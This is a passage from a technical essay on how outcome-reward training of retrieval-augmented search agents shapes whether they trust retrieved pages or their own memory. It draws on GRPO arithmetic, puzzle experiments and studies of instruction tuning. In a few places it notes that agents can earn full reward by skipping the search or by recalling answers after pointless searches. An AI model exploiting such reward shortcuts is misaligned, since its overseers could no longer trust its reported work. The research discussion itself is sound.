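| Perfect weighing | all | 0 |
| Always follow the document | r | c(1 − r) |
| Always follow memory | 1 − r | cr |

For example, if c = 0.05 and r = 0.9, then 500 of 10,000 questions are conflicts, and the document is right in 450 of them and memory in 50. An agent that always follows documents loses only those 50 questions, or half a percentage point, while one that always follows memory loses 450, or 4.5 points.

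The gain from rejecting bad pages depends on the product c(1 − r), so it can be tiny even when conflicts are common. With c = 0.5 and r = 0.99, it is again half a percentage point. This case may be closer to how search agents train. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers 14.2% of Natural Questions correctly without search, and the 7-billion-parameter version 21.2%. Such a model may disagree with a correct page quite often, but it would rarely see a wrong page on a question it had right.

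The gain from perfect weighing is also an upper limit. Suppose that, in the 5% illustration, an agent learns to reject half of the 50 wrong pages and so answers 25 more questions correctly. Rejecting 25 of the 450 right pages as well, or about 5.6%, would cancel that gain. An agent with mediocre judgment can therefore earn less reward than one that accepts every page, and in that case a reward that favors acceptance is working as designed.

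Always following documents does more harm when the agent moves to a setting with worse documents. If r falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and c stays the same, the agent loses 3.5 points instead of 0.5. Pham Van and Tran prove a general version of this. The score of any fixed rule changes linearly with the share of right documents, while the best possible score for an agent that knows the share is a convex curve that never falls below that line. They also tested thirteen existing methods on questions whose supporting facts they could alter, and none did well on both right and wrong documents. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the methods that followed the documents or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on right documents and −57 to −74 on wrong ones.

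An outcome reward does not encourage an agent to express uncertainty either. In the example where B has a 71% chance, an agent that always answers B is right 71% of the time, while one that answers B 71% of the time and A 29% of the time is right only 59% of the time. Training therefore favors always giving the likelier answer. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* about their own agents, whose choices improved during training but moved further from the ideal probabilities. How often a trained agent gives an answer may therefore be a poor guide to how confident it should be in that answer.

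### How many chances training offers

Half a point of accuracy might still be enough to teach an agent to reject bad pages, if training showed it clearly which rejections paid off. Under GRPO, a question only provides a signal if some of its rollouts succeed and others fail. If N training questions reward rejecting the document, each rollout does so successfully with probability q, and each group has G rollouts, the expected number of groups with at least one success is

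N × (1 − (1 − q)ᴳ)

With N = 50, q = 0.02 and G = 8, this comes to about 7.5 groups in one pass through the 10,000 questions. The table gives the same illustrative calculation for other values:

| Chance of success per rollout | 50 such questions | 200 such questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.02 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 28 | 114 |

A value of 0.02 is low but not absurd, since most of the models that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted a lone false sentence almost every time. Pham Van and Tran found somewhat higher success rates by looking only at questions that the model could answer unaided. Given a wrong document and permission to use its own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right on 8.2% of these questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 12.0%. (Llama declined to answer most of the rest, which an exact-match reward would score as 0.)

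In the synthetic puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a run needed about 35 groups to have an even chance of learning a rare action, though the number needed depends on the task and the training recipe. Five passes through the same questions would raise the count from 7.5 to about 37, if q stayed the same.

The 2% average could also come from one question on which the agent always rejects the page and 49 on which it never does. This would be worse, because the agent would make the same choice throughout each group and the reward would teach it nothing about rejection.

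Questions where the document is right train the agent not to reject pages. If the agent also rejects correct pages 2% of the time, about 67 of the 450 groups for these questions will contain a rollout that does so and fails. About nine times as many groups would then penalize a general willingness to reject pages as would reward it. The agent can still usefully learn to reject pages with some recognizable sign of error, but it has only a handful of successes from which to learn that sign.

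### Three training mixes

The same reward can favor opposite habits depending on the questions. The table compares three invented mixes of 10,000 questions each, with all other questions left out:

| Training mix | Only document right | Only memory right | Lost by always following documents | Lost by always following memory | Predicted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents usually right | 450 | 50 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points | Over-deference |
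| Memory usually right | 50 | 450 | 4.5 points | 0.5 points | Stubborn override |
| Document and memory agree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whichever the model already tends to make |

When retrieved documents are usually right, an agent that starts out accepting them has little reason to stop. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes this bias in its own training. Answers that use the retrieved text often earn more reward than answers that stick to memory, which can weaken the model's use of memory when the text is wrong. On one set of questions with misleading documents, models prompted to use the documents got 8.1% right, compared with 25.8% when they saw only the question. Ordinary GRPO raised the 8.1% to 19.7%, still below the score without documents. The training data included both good and bad documents, so training with hardly any bad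 ones might have helped less.

Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on how such a habit spreads. They trained a small transformer on 800 synthetic questions, some with an answer suggested by an informative source and some with one suggested by an uninformative source. They then rewarded the model for choosing the suggested answer, whatever its source. The model became much more likely to follow the uninformative source, although the informative one kept a stronger influence. In theory, with their settings, this reward multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 5.3 for either source, as if every source were equally good evidence. However, they rewarded agreement with the source, whereas a search agent is rewarded for correct answers. The two rewards are nearly the same only when documents are almost always right.

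Memory could usually be right when a model trains with a poor search engine on facts it knows well. The agent's early tendency to accept documents is then less of an obstacle. Even at a success rate of 2% per rollout, the 450 questions on which only memory is right would yield about 67 groups with at least one successful rejection of the document. Once the agent has learned to trust its memory, few rollouts succeed on the 50 questions where only the document is right, so stubborn override of those documents becomes hard to correct.

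Training can also strengthen the agent's memory. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used a right-or-wrong reward on factual questions, with no documents and no written reasoning, and attributes the gains mainly to better recall. A search agent might also learn that it can skip the search and still earn the full reward. It would then make the kind of unchecked errors Phukan and colleagues observed.

When the document and the agent's memory both give the right answer, the agent earns the same reward whether it reads the answer or recalls it. Cheng and colleagues point out that this holds even when the agent recalls the answer after a pointless search. Agreement alone therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to start relying too much on either documents or memory. The agent keeps its starting habit, or drifts for reasons unrelated to which source was right, such as a preference for shorter answers.

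Results from supervised training give some reason to expect a drift towards memory. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on a general instruction dataset and tested it on passages that contradicted its memory. During training, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35% while scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. Removing the training examples that had no passage did not prevent the fall.

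Goyal and colleagues trace the decline in models' use of context during instruction fine-tuning to examples in which the passage repeats what the model already knows. Early in training, the examples that require the passage have the largest errors, so the model learns to use it. Later, the redundant examples dominate, and the model can reduce its remaining error on them by relying on memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) also attributes the decline to examples that depend little on the user's text, and notes that these examples vary with what the model learned in pre-training.

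The same mechanism may be much weaker under an outcome reward. In supervised training, a model that already gives the right answer can still reduce its error by making that answer more probable. Under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, that incentive disappears once every rollout in the group is correct. The results of Goyal and colleagues are therefore a reason to check for stubborn override in search agents, but weak evidence that it will occur.

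A model may need some disagreement in its training data to learn to weigh its sources at all. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial text and found that factual inconsistency, which developers usually try to remove, was among the features that helped models use both memory and context well. That result concerns pre-training, so an agent may already have this ability before reinforcement learning begins.

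### Assumptions that could fail

The count of 7.5 groups is based on the assumption that an agent learns to reject bad pages only from questions where doing so earns the reward. But it may also bring this skill from other tasks. A model that has learned to distrust a failing test while programming might treat a suspicious page the same way. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw a narrower kind of transfer, in which a model that learned to switch tools after a failure also did so in situations where it had never tried the alternative during training. If skills carry over this easily, the prediction of over-deference is too pessimistic. However, the habit of accepting documents from trustworthy sources could also carry over to untrustworthy ones.

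Many newer agents also train with graded rewards, which can distinguish between rollouts that would get the same right-or-wrong score. *SIGHT* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 for a wrong answer if the agent's extracted evidence contains the correct one. When the first page is wrong, this partial reward encourages the agent to find a better page, but it doesn't encourage the agent to trust its memory when it should.

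When the model probably could not have answered on its own, Search-G1 gives extra credit to correct answers that depend on the retrieved text. When it probably could have, the extra credit goes to correct direct answers. Cheng and colleagues found that, among groups whose rollouts had equal correctness scores, this produced different rewards within nearly half of the groups on Natural Questions and more than 90% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions. The reward can therefore influence which source the model uses even when the document and the model's memory agree.

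A graded reward can also worsen an agent's deference to retrieved documents. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward measures only how well the documents support an answer, without checking it against a reference answer. An agent that correctly trusted its memory over the documents would presumably score badly.

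Finally, the formulas treat the retrieved evidence as one document that is either right or wrong. Pham Van and Tran cite a benchmark in which 57% of web queries returned paragraphs that contradicted one another. When the retrieved pages disagree, an agent can earn the reward by picking the right page, without learning when to trust its memory over every page it has found.

When several pages agree, the agent also has to judge whether they are independent. In the example where A had a probability of 80%, each page had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Two independent pages giving B would have a combined ratio of about 20, making B slightly more likely than A, at 53%. If the second page merely copied the first, the ratio would stay at 4.5 and A should still be more likely. The agent can learn this distinction from an outcome reward only if training includes questions where copied errors lead it to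 a wrong answer and at least some rollouts avoid that answer.

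## Training experiments that control how often memory fails

Nobody knows exactly how strong an ordinary pre-trained model's memory of a fact is, or how an ideal agent would respond to evidence against it. This makes it hard to tell whether reward training has made the model rely too much on retrieved documents, rely too much on its memory, or choose better between them. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the training data themselves, so that they control how often memory fails and can calculate whether the model should use its memory or the retrieved document.

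### A puzzle with a known right answer

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did this with a text puzzle. One to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle, such as a key and a hammer next to a locked chest. In the normal version, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In the changed version, only the hammer works. The game reports every failure as "nothing", so when the key fails, the player can't tell whether it was bad luck or the game has changed.

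The usual rule (keys open chests) plays the part of parametric memory, and the failed attempts are the evidence against it. If the rule has changed for a share v of chests, the probability that it has changed for this one, after k failures of the key, is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails by bad luck. With v = 0.05, the probability is 5% before the first attempt, 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

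Suppose the player has one attempt left. The hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. With v = 0.05, an ideal player switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

The researchers generated 9 million games with a scripted player that hedged. After k failures, it switched to the hammer with probability π(k), even when one tool was clearly the better choice. They trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on these games, and the models learned to hedge the same way. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, they assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the correct values.

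Next came reward training with GRPO. A rollout scored 1 if the model left the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much probability the models gave to the hammer:

| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Correct probability of a change | Hammer, before reward training | Hammer, after reward training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
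| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Reward training moved the models towards the better choice in all three rows. That was the key in one row and the hammer in the other two, even though most winning games use the key. On new puzzles, reward training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible player.

An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to weigh each case, even when the familiar rule is right 95% of the time. But these models already switched fairly often at the right moments before reward training began, an advantage that a search agent may lack.

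### When the model rarely tries the right action

To remove this advantage, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second scripted player, which tried the key until it had failed four times. The more of these games the pre-training data contained, the fewer timely switches a model was trained on. They ran reward training 210 times, using seven mixtures, ten starting models for each mixture, and three group sizes.

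When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 pre-training decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, reward training cut the starting model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key still won most games and the reward kept reinforcing its use.

The share of changed chests, the reward and the best strategy all stayed the same throughout this experiment, with the share fixed at 5%. The same training could therefore teach a model to weigh evidence well or make it more stubborn, depending on how it behaved before training. For a search agent, this means the conflict rate alone does not determine the result of training.

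The models also usually learned either all of the rules or none of them. The researchers tested nine rules, each with its own obstacle and default tool, and counted a rule as learned if the model's probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points. In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned none of the rules. It learned all nine in 53 runs and some of them in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules depend on a single mechanism for switching after a failure, though they have not looked for it inside the models.

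Near the boundary, runs seemed to succeed or fail by chance, and the same starting model could learn the switch with one group size and fail with another. A single training run of a search agent may therefore be a poor guide to what its training recipe usually produces.

### Counting successful groups

The odds of success depend on how many groups contain at least one rollout that switches in time and wins. The expected number follows the earlier formula, except that each problem i has its own chance of success per rollout, qᵢ, and the run may present it r times:

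D = Σ r × (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴳ)

summed over the different problems. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured each qᵢ on the starting model, so they could calculate D before reward training began. In a fit to 400 runs, about one run in ten learned to switch when D was 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

The number of successful rollouts was a worse predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little. The next table compares runs that all started from models with the most frequent switch and all made 102,400 attempts. The problem counts are simple arithmetic from the design:

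| Attempts per group | Problems in the run | Problems with a changed rule | Runs that learned to switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25,600 | about 1,280 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | about 320 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | about 80 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | about 20 | 1 of 10 |

With groups of 256, the hammer can win on only about 20 problems, so D can't reach 35 however many attempts the model makes on each. The conflict rate matters because the number of conflict questions in training limits how many groups can help the agent learn to handle them.

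Repeating problems helped more runs learn to switch. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs did so. Repetition also helped when they held the number of groups fixed. With groups of four, six of ten runs succeeded when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared 32 times. The count does not include this benefit because it uses the starting model's chance of success on a problem, but that chance rises during training as the model practices the problem.

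With more training, some runs that had seemed hopeless also learned to switch. At the 1 in 232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four or eight times the original training budget, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have a 50% chance of learning it.

One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 starting models. When the researchers split the same budget into eight short runs from each model, at least one of the eight succeeded for only 3 of the 10 models. Each restart discarded the previous run's progress.

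The threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer raised it two- to threefold. It rose by about half when the researchers added a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model or divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Varying the model size between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters made no detectable difference.

### Why 35 is not the threshold for a search agent

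The earlier example had 50 wrong pages that a search agent could have corrected from memory. It gave about 7.5 successful groups in one pass and 37 in five passes. On the curve fitted to the puzzle runs, these counts correspond to success rates of about 6% and just over half.

These percentages are not forecasts for search agents. The largest difference between the two settings is how often the rare action earns reward. After two failures in the puzzle, using the hammer succeeds 57% of the time and trying the key again about 34%, so an agent earns more reward if it generally switches. In the search illustration, an agent would lose reward if it generally rejected pages, so it has to learn which pages to reject, and the wrong ones may have little in common. One might give an outdated figure, another might confuse two people with the same name, and a third might be a deliberate fake. I expect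 learning to identify them to take more than 35 successful groups.

On the other hand, a large language model might need fewer, because its training data before reward training presumably includes a lot of text about unreliable sources, whereas the puzzle models are trained only on the puzzle. The puzzle models tested had at most 85 million parameters, so the results can't show whether this is true.

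The rare action also differs. In the puzzle, the model rarely gave up its memory when it should have, which resembles an agent wrongly overriding documents with its memory. An agent that accepts nearly every page instead rarely relies on its memory when it should. The counting argument should apply to both cases, because it concerns only whether an action gets the chance to succeed, but the rarity experiment tested only the first.

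Finally, the puzzle doesn't test whether an agent can learn to judge a source, because the evidence comes from the agent's own failed actions. A failed key can mislead only by bad luck, at a rate the agent can learn from its training games. A retrieved page, by contrast, may have a mistaken or dishonest author, and it contains a specific alternative to the answer the agent remembers.

As a first step towards a realistic model, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, whose prior knowledge comes from ordinary text. After one failure, it switched 95% of the time on rules it held weakly and 74% on rules it held strongly. However, it won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so the researchers could not train it with rewards.

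The same quantity does seem worth measuring in a search agent. Before training, developers could sample the agent's answers to questions paired with pages known to be wrong, and count how often it sticks with a correct answer from memory. If it almost never does, ordinary reward training is unlikely to teach it to.

### Pre-training on documents that contain errors

*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* involves documents more directly, although its models learn by predicting text rather than from rewards. The researchers invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major, and trained a small eight-layer model on paragraphs about them. To test the model, they showed it a paragraph about a person it had learned about, with the details changed, then asked it about that person.

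When each person appeared in only one paragraph per document, the model memorized the facts but never learned to read them from context. The researchers then put two differently worded paragraphs about each person into the same document, so the model could predict a detail in the second paragraph by either recalling it or copying it from the first. The model learned to do both. When the text contradicted its memory, it consistently followed the text, even though it gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.998 when asked without any text.

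The model learned to defer too much to the earlier text because that text was always right in its training data. To change this, the researchers altered 1% of the details in the first paragraph and left the second correct. The model still relied more on the text early in training, but it shifted towards its memory once that memory had become accurate.

The shift happens because copying from the first paragraph can now be right at most 99% of the time, so memory predicts better if it is more accurate than that. Training covered about 2 million sequences of text, so even one percent is a large number of examples. A search agent trained on 10,000 questions would meet only 100 conflicts at the same rate.

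But the model had replaced one blanket habit with another. It also became much worse at answering questions about people it had never seen, where it had no memory to use and had to find the answer in the text it was given. By the end of training, it answered only 31.5% of these questions correctly.

Making some people common in the data and most of them rare fixed much of this. For rare people the model still needed the text, so it kept practicing. The table shows the accuracy on unfamiliar people at the end of training:

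| Share of details altered | All people equally common | A few common, most rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When people appeared with uneven frequency and the text had 1% errors, the model came to prefer memory for the people who appeared most often and text for the rarest. It kept a memory more often when it was more confident in it. Uneven frequencies without errors did not produce this pattern. To produce it, training had to include some cases in which the text was wrong and others in which the model's memory was no help.

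This resembles case-by-case weighing, but the model's choice depended only on its confidence in its memory. The choice should also depend on how reliable the text is, but the model had no way to learn which texts were suspicious because the altered details were random.

The researchers then tested whether later training could change the balance, using only 1,000 people and 500 steps. A model pre-trained on data with 1% errors relied less on memory after further training on clean data. A model pre-trained on clean data learned to keep its confident memories after further training on data with errors. The first result resembles a possible risk for search agents, since a short period without errors weakened a useful habit from pre-training. But here too, the model was trained on the correct answers and did not have to discover them.

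### How instruction tuning first raises and then lowers reliance on context

Goyal and colleagues studied a different stage of training, instruction tuning, in which a model learns from written examples of requests and good responses. They found a rise and fall that they called context-parametric inversion. It appeared in Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, on each of three instruction datasets.

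One of their tests uses passages about invented world events. The share of Llama2-7B's answers that followed the passage rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. Another test asks the model to break a familiar pattern, for example by ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Compliance rose from 40% to 70% and then fell. It peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting. Telling the model to put the passage ahead of its own knowledge did not prevent the decline.

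Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by removing examples from the training data. About 5% of the examples in one dataset, Alpaca, mentioned countries or their capitals. Training without these examples still made the model less likely to answer with a false capital given in a passage, so memorizing the tested facts does not fully explain the decline. Training only on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word, also produced a decline.

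Removing the quarter of examples whose responses the model could predict most easily without the passage did work. It almost eliminated the decline on the Alpaca examples that include passages, and eliminated it completely on SQuAD. This is the best evidence that examples in which the passage and the model's memory agree cause the problem.

Their theoretical argument uses a one-layer model with a single attention head. Its input has three parts, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", where "Bangkok" is the context and "Thailand" the subject. Attention determines how much each part contributes to the answer. The researchers prove that, when the weights that store facts are frozen, the first training step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back towards the subject. This matches the earlier explanation that redundant examples dominate training once the model has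 learned to use the context.

The proof assumes a suitable learning rate and at least as many examples that need the context as examples that don't. It is a long way from a real network, but attention to the passage in Llama2-7B also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. (The researchers make no causal claim about this.)

If the weights that store facts can change too, the model starts to memorize the answers to the examples that needed the context. Those examples can then be answered without the context, so they also train the model to rely on memory. Something similar might happen to a search agent that trains on the same questions many times, because it could learn the answers it first had to look up.

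None of the other remedies worked well on every test. Adding passages with swapped names, equal to 10% of the Alpaca data, helped on similar biographies but not on the altered sayings. SQuAD accuracy also fell from 76% to 62%. Adding 1% of such data to another dataset helped very little. Training only the weights that control attention helped on the invented world events but not on the biographies or sayings, and it could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

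### Conflicting results about instruction tuning

Other comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning seem to contradict each other. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Pythia-6.9B gave the false capital stated in the text 5% of the time before tuning and 78% after, while OLMo-7B went from 39% to 72%. Both models were tuned on Tulu, which Goyal and colleagues also used.

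The results differ partly because the teams measured at different times. The increases for Pythia and OLMo were measured between the start and end of tuning, whereas Goyal and colleagues measured throughout. In their main example, Llama2-7B ended slightly above where it began, so comparing only the start and end would have shown a small rise and missed the peak. The much larger rise in Pythia probably also depends on the test, which used only capitals.

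Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found a shift in the opposite direction when they compared three base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. They presented each false fact in two ways. One was a single sentence, such as a statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The other was a short passage that also described his supposed career in the NBA. The table shows how often each model followed the false fact, in percent:

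| Model | Single sentence, base / tuned | Coherent passage, base / tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 / 26.3 | 98.3 / 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 / 22.0 | 100.0 / 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 / 36.9 | 99.7 / 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made the models much more skeptical of a bare assertion but barely changed their response to a fluent passage. The added skepticism may not be general, since most of the larger models that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted a lone false sentence almost every time. Released models have also usually had other training besides instruction tuning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

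Pandere and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads determined the outcome of these conflicts before and after tuning. When they suppressed the five heads that most strongly pushed the model toward the context, the base version of Gemma followed the false sentence 83 points less often. Suppressing random heads in similar layers had almost no effect. Tuning seems to have adjusted an existing mechanism, which fits other experiments where small amounts of training quickly changed a model's preference.

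The format of a conversation can also matter. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* found that tuned models lost some of their ability to use the user's text when the researchers applied the chat template, the fixed wrapper that marks who is speaking. To counter this, the researchers marked the training examples that depend on the context so that the model could learn to treat them differently. A search agent's pages arrive in their own format, so a chat template may have a different effect on how the agent uses them.

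In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) varied how useful the context was during supervised training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents.

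Relevant documents made these models defer more to what they read, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that redundant passages eventually made models rely more on memory again. The results may differ because of which source better predicts the training answers. In Goyal and colleagues' theory, memory is the better predictor on redundant examples. The exam questions are hard, so the Qwen3 models probably could not answer many of them from memory and gained more from reading. The invented biographies also fit this explanation, since copying from a clean first paragraph always gives the right answer.

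In a further experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models on artificial tasks with worked examples in the context. On simple operations with bits and strings, more examples made the models more dependent on them, so consistently wrong examples did more damage. The effect did not appear on arithmetic, and it appeared on a letter-substitution cipher only with the longest contexts. Measurements of the training gradients suggest that the models came to depend on the examples where copying their pattern was easier than learning the rule.

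Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that relevant documents shifted training pressure from the feed-forward layers, which researchers often link to stored facts, towards attention. Training only the attention layers made the models more vulnerable to misleading documents than training only the feed-forward layers did. Search-R1 leaves the retrieved text out of its loss, but this would not prevent such a shift, because the documents still help the model produce rewarded answers.

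### Supervised and reward training compared

Supervised training can teach a response that the model almost never gives, because it shows the model the right answer directly. Suppose a question has one right answer, to which the model gives probability p. One supervised step raises the score of that answer in proportion to 1 − p. An outcome reward does so, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p), because the model has to produce the answer before it can earn anything. (GRPO without division by the standard deviation adds only a constant factor that depends on the group size.)

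| Current probability of the right answer | Supervised push | Average push from an outcome reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0196 |

In the top row, the supervised push is 50 times as strong. This helps explain why altering 1% of details was enough to change a model's preference in pre-training, while models that hardly ever tried the hammer in the puzzle learned nothing when 5% of chests were changed. In the supervised experiment, the model saw the right answer in every conflict.

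In the bottom row, the two pushes are almost equal. An outcome reward therefore still strengthens answers that the model nearly always gets right, but only in the occasional group that contains a wrong rollout. Supervised training also targets one exact text, so a model with the fact in memory can still have a large error on the wording, and it can use its memory to reduce that error. An exact-match reward scores only the short final answer. This is another reason to expect a weaker late decline under an outcome reward than the one Goyal and colleagues observed.

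Supervised training also affects what a later outcome reward can teach, because it sets how often the agent tries each response when reward training begins. Search-R1's agents began as Qwen2.5 models. In tests by Pandere and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model followed every coherent false passage, and the tuned version followed 87.8% of them. The tests measured only each model's single most likely answer, so sampled rollouts might reject false passages more often. But the base model, at least, would probably reject very few coherent false passages at the start of reward training, so the reward would have few correct rejections to reinforce.

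## Measurements on search agents trained by reinforcement learning

To test the prediction that real search agents defer too much to retrieved pages, researchers need to count how often pages contradicted an agent's memory during training, then test what the trained agent does. Researchers have published many tests of trained agents, but most measure related behaviors instead of over-deference. An agent may search on every question and still answer from memory, or it may search rarely and base its answers on whatever it finds. Researchers therefore need separate measurements of how often an agent searches, how much its answer depends on the results, and which answer it gives when a page contradicts its memory.

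Almost all the agents below are Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, described in papers from 2025 and 2026. The results may not hold for the much larger agents that companies now deploy.

### What the agents encounter in training

Later work has largely kept Search-R1's training questions and its 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses both, along with Search-R1's retriever. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches the same copy of Wikipedia but trains on 8,192 questions balanced by difficulty.

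Both of Search-R1's question sets take their answers from Wikipedia, so the answer key and the pages the agent retrieves come from the same encyclopedia at about the same date. The agent sees no spam, rumors or deliberate fakes. A page that misleads it is probably accurate but about something else, such as a person with the same name.

These papers report accuracy and search behavior, not a conflict rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer without searching, and it got 23.1% of questions right on average over seven test sets. Its memory therefore failed on 76.9%. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with search, and the text it retrieved contained the correct answer in 59.5% of attempts. If both figures applied to one agent on one set of questions, memory would be wrong while the retrieved text contained the right answer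 on at least

76.9 + 59.5 − 100 = 36.4%

of them. Memory would be right while the retrieved text lacked the answer on at most 23.1%. The true figure is probably much lower, because the subjects a small model remembers tend to be famous ones that a retriever also finds easily. And a page that lacks the answer doesn't necessarily give a different one.

This estimate is crude because it combines two teams' agents, it uses test questions instead of training questions, and a correct answer can appear in a passage by chance. But it suggests that conflicts are not rare for small search agents, although conflicts where memory is right and the page is wrong are rare. This matches the first of the three training mixes discussed earlier, in which documents are usually right and the predicted error is over-deference to them.

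### Whether the agent searches

Search-R1's agents learned to search more as training went on. During the first 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter base model mostly cut filler from its responses. After that it began to search frequently, and its reward rose sharply.

Lin and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter version and found that it searched on every question. They also asked it to answer each question from memory alone, and it was right on 27.6% of them. To score an agent's decisions, they treat "no search needed" as the outcome to detect and compute an F1 score, which combines two shares:

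- **Precision:** of the questions on which the agent skipped the search, the share it could answer from memory.
- **Recall:** of the questions it could answer from memory, the share on which it skipped the search.

An agent that never skips a search scores 0, as Search-R1 did.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, looked at single steps instead of whole questions. They took 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, a similar agent, and ran them on four sets of questions that require several facts. For every search, they asked the model to answer its own query using only its memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 got the answer right on 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher on 20.2%, and Wu and colleagues call these searches unnecessary. (The closeness of 27.7% to the 27.6% above is a coincidence, since one counts search steps and the other counts questions.)

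Researchers use an answer key to judge a search unnecessary, but the agent doesn't have that key. The kind of search that confirms a correct memory would also expose an outdated one. Phukan and colleagues found that agents gave outdated answers because they had never checked them. Over-search takes time and money, but its effect on accuracy depends on how the agent responds when a page contradicts its memory. If the agent accepts every page, each extra search on a question it can already answer could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

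The same agents also failed to search when they should have. Wu and colleagues checked the steps in which an agent stated something without searching, and found errors in 34.0% of these steps for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher. When R1-Searcher answered without searching at all, the error rate was over 72%. They treat these rates as a measure of under-search, but some of the errors may have come from misreading earlier results or from faulty reasoning. Search-R1's error rate was 48.7% on questions where it searched four times, which a lack of searching seems unlikely to explain.

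Wang and colleagues trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter agents on exact-match reward alone and looked for three faults: answering without a search, repeating a query, and issuing a malformed or meaningless query. The smaller agent made at least one of these faults in 23.4% of its attempts. The retrieved text contained the correct answer in 43.2% of those attempts, compared with 64.5% of the others. For the larger agent, these two retrieval rates were 37.4% and 67.9%.

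The faults may not have caused the whole difference, because a hard question makes an agent more likely to repeat itself and also more likely to fail. Among the smaller agent's attempts that never retrieved the answer, two thirds showed none of the three faults. (The accuracy figures need some care too. Wang and colleagues give 19.8% for attempts with a fault and 52.0% for those without, which would average to about 44.5%, but they report 36.0% for the agent overall.)

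Lin and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm, GRPO, and their agent searched on almost every question. Their smaller, balanced set of training questions could explain the difference, or it may just be chance variation between the two runs. Either way, a statement such as "Search-R1 always searches" describes one trained model and may not hold for every agent trained with the same recipe.

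### What a useless search engine teaches

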